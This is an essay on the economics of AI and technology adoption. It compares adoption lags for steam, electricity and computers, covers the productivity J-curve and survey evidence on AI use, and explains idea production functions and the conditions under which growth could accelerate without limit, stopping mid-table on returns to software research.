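Laboratory work requires both knowledge that AI has and movements that it has to learn. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that AI had progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biology depends on real experiments. In the work it describes, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio asked GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes, people carried them out and reported the results, and after several rounds the procedure was 79 times as efficient.

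OpenAI also had a robot carry out part of the work. The robot reproduced the relative improvement from the model's changes to the recipe, but it grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as a person did, so human technicians were still more skilled at the procedure. OpenAI suspected small differences in how precisely the robot measured liquids, controlled temperature and handled the cells.

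Robots can improve with practice, though. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. Robots running it made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robots' output and roughly halved their failures. These jobs are simple compared with a machinist's, and the robots needed many attempts to learn them.

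Training robots would still have very different economics from training apprentices, because each apprentice has to practice separately. Training 1,000 apprentices for seven years each takes 7,000 years of practice, and training another 1,000 takes 7,000 more. Suppose that robots learn so slowly that they need 7,000 robot-years to master the same trade. A fleet of 10,000 could accumulate that experience in a little over eight months if the robots shared everything they learned, and every later robot could start with the skill. Skill would then be scarce only until somebody had built and trained the fleet. This assumes that a skill learned on one robot transfers to other robots and to unfamiliar buildings, but such transfers have often failed.

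So far AI has increased the supply of explanations most, at least in mathematics, and the supply of physical skill least. The effect on growth depends on how easily one can make up for another. Let E, T and S be the supplies of explanations, techniques and skill, each equal to 1 today. If they are strong complements, a simple formula for the rate of useful improvement R is their harmonic mean:

R = 3 / (1/E + 1/T + 1/S)

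If they can replace one another more easily, the geometric mean (E × T × S)^(1/3) is a better guide. The two formulas give very different answers for the same invented increases:

| Explanations | Techniques | Skill | R, strong complements | R, easier substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

If skill and explanations are strong complements, doubling skill adds far more than another tenfold increase in explanations, but the extra explanations add more if they can substitute for skill more easily. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between industries.

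Knowledge has sometimes replaced skill. Potters judged the heat of a kiln by eye, which took years to learn, until Josiah Wedgwood devised a way in 1782 to measure it from the shrinkage of small pieces of clay. AI could similarly reduce the need for skill by designing instruments that replace a technician's judgement or products that are easier to assemble. If it did so widely, it could raise output before robots could work as well as people.

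## Measuring how fast inventions became output: steam, electricity, computers and AI

An invention raises output only after firms have installed it and learned to use it well. Economists call the time from a technology's invention to its wide productive use the *adoption lag*. Productivity figures for the whole English economy can't isolate the lag for steam, but economists can use growth accounting to estimate how much a single technology added to growth in each period.

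### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculates what steam added each year to the growth of output per worker in Britain:

contribution = s_K · k + s_Y · a

The first term is capital deepening, the effect of giving each worker more steam power. Here k is the growth of steam capital per worker, and s_K is the share of national income that that capital's owners earn. The second term is the effect of cheaper steam power, where a is TFP growth in supplying it and s_Y is steam power's share of output.

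For stationary engines between 1870 and 1910, the calculation has three steps:

1. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and the engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income, so capital deepening contributed 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 percentage points a year.
2. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Multiplying that £3.9 saving by 9.66 million horsepower gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over 40 years this is 0.05 points a year, which is the second term.
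3. Together they contributed 0.14 points a year.

Adding railways gives the total for steam:

| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts puts the lag after Watt's 1769 patent at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the patent. The two figures correspond to the start and end of the same period, 1850 to 1870.

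Steam contributed little before 1830 because Britain had so few engines. In 1830 they supplied 160,000 horsepower, no more than water did, and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so many manufacturers had no reason to give up their waterwheels.

High-pressure engines eventually made steam power much cheaper. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, had used them since early in the nineteenth century, but they were not economical in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. By 1870 a horsepower cost £8 a year. Work that had taken 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 pounds with a Watt engine and 5 pounds with a mid-century high-pressure engine.

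Engineers put much more effort into using high-pressure steam after about 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel, but they also had to learn to make boilers that could withstand the pressure.

The figure of 80 years also combines two inventions. Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points at steam's peak, and the first major line opened only in 1830. Railways added 0.16 points a year over the next two decades, mostly because companies built so many of them. Measured from 1830, the railway's lag was less than 20 years.

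### Electricity

American factories took about as long to benefit fully from electricity as Victorian Britain took to build its railways. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the factories switched from steam. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts.

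Factories began using electric motors in 1883, and at first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. In the 1890s some firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" remained common through the First World War. The last stage, "unit drive", put a separate motor on every machine, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

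Unit drive saved some energy, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even a 25 per cent saving in fuel would have cut total costs by less than 1 per cent. Manufacturers gained far more from rearranging the factory, often reporting 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives figures for factory power and output per hour, from which the growth rates below follow:

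| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous decade (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 2.4 |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1919 | 53% | 1.1 |
| 1929 | 78% | 5.6 |

Electricity's share of factory power had risen from 5 to 53 per cent by 1919 without any acceleration in productivity. Over the next decade, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. An observer in 1919 who assumed that factories with electricity were already using it productively would have wrongly concluded either that the gains had already happened or that there would be none.

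The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990 by comparing the electric dynamo with the computer. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) found that manufacturing TFP grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been widespread.

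They attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old plant has running costs of $90 per product, while a new electric plant would need $75 in running costs and $25 to repay its construction. The owner keeps the old plant because the new one would cost $100 in total. By 1904 most observers already expected unit drive to win for nearly all large tools, so the later part of the delay had little to do with missing ideas.

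The surge had other causes besides electricity. Power became much cheaper after 1914, partly because regional utilities were no longer regulated by individual towns. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers new reasons to use labour well just as they were building new plants, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 5 per cent came from electric motors.

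### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This remark became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth then rose sharply in the late 1990s. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) quotes Solow's remark in a comparison of steam, electricity and computing.

Crafts reproduces estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that use the same method as the steam figures:

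| Period | Contribution of computers, software and telecoms (points a year) | Growth in US output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 2.43 |

Information technology's contribution rose by 0.92 points between the last two periods, enough to account for the whole acceleration. Of the 1.79 points it contributed in the later period, 1.02 came from firms using more equipment and software, and 0.77 came from efficiency gains in the industries that made them.

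Even before Solow's remark, computers were contributing more to growth than steam had at its peak. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, which adds nearly 0.2 percentage points to the computer figures. Without that adjustment, the contribution in the earliest period would still be about 0.5 points. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, suggests that the real paradox is that economists expected more from computers so soon.

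For all three technologies, these estimates omit most spillovers, such as the gains from better factory layouts. They also do not show what would have happened otherwise. Without railways or computers, some of the same money would have gone into other useful investments.

### Choosing the dates

A common error is to start the clock at an invention when firms were really waiting for a usable version of it. Starting from later versions shortens all of these lags:

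| Technology | Early version | More widely usable version | Large gains begin | Lag from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engine | Watt's patent, 1769 | Lancashire boiler, early 1840s | 1850 | 81 or about 10 years |
| Electric power in factories | Electricity on sale, 1882 | Practical alternating-current motor, 1892 | 1919 | 37 or 27 years |
| Computers | First commercial machines, about 1951 | Mass-market personal computer, 1981 | 1996 | 45 or 15 years |

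This correction can also be misused. If "usable" just means "good enough to spread quickly", every technology has a short lag by definition. Someone could date usable factory electricity from the cheap power of 1917 and get a lag of two years. The test of usability should therefore be independent of how fast the technology spread, such as the price at which it becomes cheaper than the old technology for a typical firm.

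For AI, most of the uncertainty is about which version to count from. If ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the usable version, lags of 10 to 27 years would put large gains between about 2033 and 2050. If it was more like Watt's engine, lags of 37 to 81 years would put them between 2060 and 2104. Three technologies are too few for a reliable average, and AI has improved much faster since 2022 than steam engines did after 1769.

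### Lags between countries

The best-known estimate of the average lag between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it is 45 years. It comes from Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. A 2008 draft of the paper gave 47 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and Mestieri, reports 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, reports 41 years for 31 technologies.

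These averages include many poor countries that were far from where the inventions were made, so they are a bad guide to when AI will raise output in the United States. They also measure when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it. Comin and Mestieri treat the amount of use separately, as the intensity of adoption. In the WIPO paper, intensity in developing economies is about 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones.

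Comin and Hobijn find that newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. Some of this trend may be an artefact, since a technology invented in 1990 could not have shown a 45-year lag by 2010. But other evidence also suggests faster diffusion. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that gaps between countries in their use of a technology shrink by about 4 per cent a year, and so halve in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

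### The productivity J-curve

Adopting a technology can lower measured productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained this in 2021 with their "productivity J-curve", which Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has applied to AI. Firms have to retrain staff, reorganise their data and redesign their work. This work takes paid hours, but statisticians mostly do not count the results as output or investment.

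Take a firm whose 100 workers each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI for two years, after which everyone returns to production and output is 10 per cent higher than at the start:

| Year | Workers producing | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
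| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent in the first year, though the firm is building something valuable. In the third year it rises by 16 per cent, which overstates the gain because part of the rise comes from the five workers returning to their old jobs. An economist who saw only one of those years would badly underestimate or overestimate AI's effect.

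In an interview in the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says that most firms have not really applied AI on a large scale. He says some have hired many people to explore it but have no extra output yet, while perhaps 10 per cent have worked out how to use it and have become much more productive.

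Gains and losses could cancel out in such an economy. If firms with 20 per cent of output became 5 per cent less productive, firms with 10 per cent of output became 10 per cent more productive and the rest did not change, average productivity would stay the same. It would then rise by 10 per cent if every firm caught up with the leaders.

But the J-curve can become an excuse for weak results, because a useless technology would leave productivity flat too. Evidence for the curve would have to include firms whose productivity fell after they adopted AI and then rose above that of similar firms that never adopted it.

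### How widely and deeply people use AI

AI has spread among workers much faster than earlier technologies. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. The internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates AI reached in two, and personal computers took 20 years to get into most American homes.

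Estimates of the share of firms using AI vary widely. The Federal Reserve's Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports from Census Bureau data that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Gowder, summarising the same work, adds that over 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries at about the same time, in which 69 per cent of businesses reported using AI.

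The surveys asked different people different questions, and firm size probably matters too. If one company with 500 workers uses AI and nine shops with five workers each do not, only 10 per cent of firms have adopted it, but that one firm employs 92 per cent of the workers. Figures weighted by employment or sales are therefore more useful for studying output.

None of these numbers measures how much people use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of American executives, also describes adoption as widespread but shallow. American factories were in a similar position around 1914, when electricity supplied about 40 per cent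 of their power, mostly through shafts that drove the machines.

### Productivity so far

American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 per cent after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). But Furman told 冯 in July 2026 that growth had averaged 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019.

Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the pickup in productivity growth. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Imas also came to see signs of AI in the national figures after a large upward revision in early 2026 (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). Carollo and colleagues think the pickup comes mostly from causes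 that predate generative AI.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, goes further. He told 冯 that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen on 2026 data. Mihov's test is stricter than Brynjolfsson's, because output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. But it would also miss the uncounted investment in the J-curve, and TFP is too erratic over a year or two to be conclusive.

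Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If growth would otherwise have been 1.6 per cent a year, AI explains roughly a seventh of the improvement. Nearly all of that half point must have come after ChatGPT's release, or about 0.14 points a year. Steam was contributing only 0.02 points a year half a century after Watt's patent. However, the AI figure is one economist's judgement, whereas the steam figure comes from a full set of accounts.

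In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives perceived larger gains from AI than those measured. One reason could be that people do not spend all the time they save on more work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* criticises estimates that assume they do. If AI saves 5 per cent of working hours but workers put only half of that time to productive use, output rises by about 2.5 per cent.

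AI's contribution could grow quickly. If AI capital earned 1 per cent of national income and grew by 40 per cent a year per worker, capital deepening alone would add 0.4 percentage points a year, slightly more than steam added at its peak. Steam power per worker did not grow much faster than 5 per cent a year in any period that Crafts studied.

### What data centres add to GDP

Building equipment for AI raises GDP even if nobody uses it well, so economists have to separate spending on AI from the productivity it brings. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the spending. By the third quarter of 2026, American investment in data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

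Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that 75 per cent of the extra investment came from abroad, which leaves 1.3 × 0.25 = 0.33 per cent of GDP in domestic production. Adding the stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend, raises the total effect to about 0.6 per cent. These are effects on the level of GDP after more than two years, so the effect on annual growth was smaller. Furman also warns that this is only one model.

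Furman's calculation excludes any productivity gains from AI. He believes they have begun on a small scale, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He told 冯 that he expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year, and he rejects talk in Silicon Valley of 10 per cent.

Dependence on imports may also mean that this boom raises American productivity less than the 1990s boom did. In the 1990s, more than two-fifths of information technology's contribution came from greater efficiency in making the equipment. If foreign factories now make most of the chips and servers, much of this kind of gain will appear in other countries' statistics, although American firms still benefit from designing chips and from cheaper computing.

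### Why AI could spread faster, and what could still delay it

Most of the network that AI needs already exists. American farms waited more than 30 years for electricity after the cities had it, because somebody had to build the lines, but office workers can use AI on their existing computers. Developers can also improve a model for all their customers at once. A Lancashire mill owner had to buy a new boiler to get high-pressure steam, whereas a firm that uses AI badly in 2026 may get a much better system in 2027 without installing anything. Based on the experience of computing, Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did.

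AI might also help with its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI could do what skilled workers did in the past and figure out how to use a new technology in unfamiliar settings. For example, it could train a firm's staff or write the software that connects the firm's old databases. Steam engines could not help design the mills that used them, and this difference is the best reason to doubt that AI will repeat the historical lags.

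How much AI helps depends on what it can find out. Appel and colleagues conclude from business use of Claude that complex tasks require the right context, and that some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise to supply it. Employees may not want to share what they know with a system that could replace them. Managers also have to agree on who will do what, which can take months even when everyone knows the answer.

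Regulation can slow adoption or speed it up, as it did when American utilities were no longer controlled by individual towns. Liability is likely to be a problem wherever mistakes are expensive. Suppose a radiologist spends ten minutes on a scan, seven reading it and three checking and signing the report. If AI did all the reading but the hospital still needed a doctor to check the report and take responsibility for it, each doctor could handle at most 3.3 times as many scans, however good the AI became. Hospitals could want more radiologists as scans became cheaper, and Mihov told 冯 that demand for radiologists has risen. The essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats constraints like these as a reason to expect decades of gradual change.

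New firms can avoid much of the reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start, as some manufacturers did in the 1890s when they built new plants around electric motors. If AI became fully productive only in new firms, and those firms captured 5 per cent of old firms' remaining output each year, they would account for half of the economy's output after about 14 years. At 10 per cent a year, this would take about seven years.

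## Estimating the returns to research and using them in AI growth models

Faster adoption of existing technology brings its gains forward, but long-run growth depends on how fast technology improves, and therefore on how much improvement each increase in research produces. Economists describe this relationship with the idea production function. Fairly small changes to its parameters can turn a model in which AI adds a percentage point or two to growth into one in which growth explodes.

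### Research effort and technology

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of estimating the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure with TFP. S is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the Aghion–Howitt model, measures how much it helps to do more research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41 per cent faster, perhaps because many researchers duplicate each other's work.

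The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. If β is 3, a given research effort produces an eighth as much growth once the level of technology has doubled. Aghion and Howitt's model effectively sets β to 0, so doubling research doubles growth permanently.

Technology grows at a steady rate only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls. If research effort grows at rate g_S and technology at rate g_A, then S^λ grows at λ·g_S and A^(−β) shrinks at β·g_A. Setting the two equal gives:

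g_A = (λ/β) · g_S

With λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows by about 1.3 per cent a year if research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, and by about 13 per cent if research effort grows by 40 per cent. If research effort stops growing, technology growth gradually falls towards zero.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When λ is 1, r is also the percentage by which technology rises when cumulative research effort (all research done so far) rises by 1 per cent. If r is one-third, a tenfold increase in cumulative research roughly doubles technology (10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15).

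Technology growth takes time to reach its new steady rate. If research growth jumped from 4 to 40 per cent a year, technology growth would be about 6 per cent after five years and 11 per cent after ten, with continuous compounding. A single large increase in research would instead raise technology growth immediately, and the effect would then fade. If AI made research effort ten times as large overnight, and effort then went back to growing by 4 per cent a year, technology growth would jump to 13 per cent. It would then fall to 5 per cent after five years and 3.4 per cent after ten, on its way back to 1.3 per cent, so extrapolating from the first year would badly overestimate later growth.

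### When growth accelerates without limit

In these examples something outside the model determines how fast research grows. AI could change that, because better technology might produce more artificial researchers. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to technology, so that S = c·A for some constant c. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

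Growth accelerates without limit as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1. A 1 per cent increase in research then eventually yields more than 1 per cent more technology, which in turn yields more than 1 per cent more research. If r is below 1, each round of increases is smaller than the one before and growth slows down.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask when AI could cause such a "singularity". Taken literally, the model implies that if research is fully automated and r is above 1, technology becomes infinite at a definite date. In the symbols used here, their solution for the time left is 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the current growth rate. No real economy can reach infinite technology, so the date only shows when something outside the model would have to intervene.

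The singularity can be far away even when the condition holds. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and technology grows by 2 per cent a year at first, the singularity is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years away. Growth is only 4 per cent after 50 years, but it reaches 20 per cent after 90 and passes 30 per cent in year 94.

The condition is weaker if AI also automates production and people reinvest the output in machines. Erdil and colleagues show this with an economy in which output is Y = A·K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α is the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more machines. People invest a constant share of output in new machines, and research effort grows as fast as the machine stock. Steady growth then has to meet two requirements:

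1. Machines and output grow at the same rate, g. Output growth is g = g_A + α·g, so g_A = (1 − α)·g.
2. Research grows at rate g too, so g_A = r·g.

Both can be true only if r = 1 − α. Growth accelerates without limit if r + α is greater than 1 and slows if it is less than 1. With r at 0.32, a common estimate for the American economy, α would have to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If machines could do everything, α would be 1 and any positive r would be enough.

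Full automation of production would make growth accelerate even without automated research. Output would equal A·K, where A is the level of technology and K is capital. It would grow at g_A, the growth rate of technology, plus the investment rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. An economy might invest 25 per cent of its output, lose 5 per cent of its capital each year and produce 0.3 units of output per unit of capital. If its technology grows by 1.3 per cent a year, its output grows by 1.3 + 7.5 − 5 = 3.8 per cent a year. Output growth reaches 11.3 per cent a year once A has doubled, but that takes about 53 years.

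History gives some reason to doubt that α would rise so far. In the simplest model that Aghion and colleagues discuss, growth follows the earlier formula g = a/s, where labour is the fixed input and its share, s, is 1 − α. The model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as steam, electricity and computers automated more tasks. But both stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

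Aghion and colleagues attribute this to weak links, which shift spending towards whatever still needs labour. In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so almost all tasks are eventually automated. Capital's share of income nevertheless levels off at about one-third, so α never gets near 0.68.

Research has weak links too, such as drug trials, and Aghion and colleagues conclude that these can prevent explosive growth. But their conclusion holds only if some tasks are still left to people, because an AI system that could do all of them would remove the weak links.

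### Estimates from population since prehistory

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used population as a proxy for research effort. A larger population should produce more ideas, and everyone can benefit from them because one person's use of an idea doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people instead of making them richer. The additional people then produce more ideas, and Kremer's model predicts that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

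DeLong (1998) reports that Kremer found this to be roughly true until 1950, and gives population figures from which the growth rates below follow:

| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 | 0.03 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.51 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 | 0.81 |
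| 1900–1950 | 1,800 | 0.66 |

Growth clearly tends to rise with population, but the relationship is loose. Growth in the first millennium AD was only about a third as fast as in the millennium before, even though the population at its start was more than three times as large as at the start of the earlier one. The oldest figures are little better than informed guesses.

Kremer's other test compares societies that lost contact with each other when rising seas separated the Americas and Australia from the rest of the world after the last ice age. Those with larger initial populations had faster technological change. This is better evidence that population caused the progress, since none could borrow ideas from the others. But there were only a few such societies, and the more populous ones also had more land and probably more useful plants and animals.

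Kremer's pattern implies a lower bound on r. Let z be land's elasticity, the percentage by which output rises with 1 per cent more land. If income per person stays constant, technology has to rise by z per cent for population L to rise by 1 per cent. Combined with the idea production function, this makes population growth proportional to L^(λ − zβ). Growth then accelerates only if λ/β is greater than z, which was about 0.54 in Bouscasse and colleagues' figures for England before industrialization. This is the same condition as r + α > 1, with people in place of machines.

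If that land elasticity was typical and the other parameters stayed constant, the long acceleration in the table requires returns to research above about 0.5. Modern estimates for the whole American economy are much lower, so either the returns have fallen since then or population is a poor measure of research.

*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999, a draft of a paper published in 2001) puts the same feedback into a fuller model, which also produces thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by rapid growth. Population alone wasn't enough to explain the timing of the transition. The most important factor in the simulations was a rise in the share of output that went to inventors, which Jones connects with better institutions such as property rights. Jones took the population figures from Kremer, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks.

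In *Four Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Madsen, Ang and Banerjee (2010) used British data from 1620 to 2006 and counted patents as well as people. They concluded that innovation was an important force behind the Industrial Revolution. They also found that British growth fits a theory in which growth depends on research relative to the size of the economy. Under that theory, a permanently higher share of research would raise growth permanently, whereas in Jones's equation the effect fades when β is above 0. Patents are an awkward measure over such a long period, though, because Britain made them far cheaper in 1852. Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can make research look more or less productive than it is.

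### Estimates from modern research

The best-known modern estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured American research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. According to Erdil and colleagues, effort measured this way grew by 5.15 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while TFP grew by 1.41 per cent. Research effort therefore rose nearly thirtyfold over the period, and TFP rose about two and a half times.

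Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r = 1.41/5.15 = 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method gives a β of about 3.1 when λ is 1, or an r of 0.32. Progress per unit of research effort has halved roughly every 13 years. Mokyr replies that science keeps providing better tools. This may explain why progress has continued, but the tools have not prevented each unit of progress from requiring much more research effort.

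Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the same data, allowing for random variation, and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. The more basic problem they found is that research effort and TFP both rose so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. The data can't even exclude a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect on technology. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove American productivity needs reasons other than these data.

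There are other good reasons, since engineers can trace many products to particular research programmes. So 0.25 to 0.32 is a sensible working range, but the two figures are less certain than their closeness suggests. Both come from the same dataset and rest on the assumption that American research produced American TFP growth, although the United States also uses foreign ideas.

Patent data give a different result. Porter and Stern (2000), in *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, studied patenting across rich countries and found that research productivity rose in proportion to the stock of ideas already discovered, which amounts to a β of 0 and gives no sign that ideas get harder to find. The working paper *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion, as its title indicates. These results can be consistent with a low r for TFP if inventors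 keep producing patents but each patent adds less to output. The TFP estimate is more useful for forecasting growth because firms and households benefit from what an idea can do, not from the number of patents.

### Why these estimates may not carry over to AI

The measure of research effort can determine which side of the threshold an estimate of r falls on. The American population grew by about 1.2 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, so using population as the measure, as Kremer did, gives an r of 1.41/1.2, or about 1.2. That implies growth would accelerate without limit if research kept up with technology. Using research spending instead gives an r of 0.27. Almost all of the difference comes from the rising share of Americans who do research. That share also changed over the centuries Kremer studied, but nobody recorded it.

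Even a good count of researchers may cover the wrong ones. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the decline depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not find a sensible way to add it all up. The problem is worse for long-run estimates, because a farmer who tried a new crop rotation was doing research that no record would show.

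Knowledge also became easier to access. A discovery in 1300 might reach a few monasteries, whereas one in 1800 could reach thousands of readers through journals and encyclopedias. If ideas spread more widely as population grew, growth would accelerate even if the returns to research stayed the same, and a researcher using a model with only population in it would attribute the whole acceleration to the number of people. AI will make some knowledge even easier to access, but probably not by as much as printing did, since most researchers can already find most published work.

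Quality is hard to measure on both sides of the equation. A typical college graduate of 1949 was different from one of 2015. If universities and firms hired the best researchers first, later recruits were less productive and effective effort grew more slowly than the headcount. If effective effort had grown by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 5.15, r would be 0.40. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as developers run more of them, so this source of diminishing returns might not apply to AI.

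TFP has the opposite problem, because estimating it requires assumptions about everything else in the economy. Erdil and colleagues give the example of China. One study finds that Chinese TFP grew by 3.6 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004. A standard international dataset puts growth close to zero, largely because it assigns China a higher output in 1978. If research effort had grown by 5 per cent a year, r would be 0.72 using the first figure and close to zero using the second.

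Finally, rising incomes no longer lead to larger populations, so the feedback in Kremer's model has stopped working. AI might restore it if output can buy machines that do research, which is the premise of Roodman's and Davidson's forecasts. The historical estimates are some evidence that such a feedback can operate, but poor evidence of how strong it would be with machines.

### Returns in AI software research

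Some forecasters think acceleration could begin inside AI development. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the simple condition applies. Progress accelerates without extra hardware if r for software is above 1.

Members of the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. They measured progress by how much less computing a program needed to achieve the same result, and research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject:

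| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

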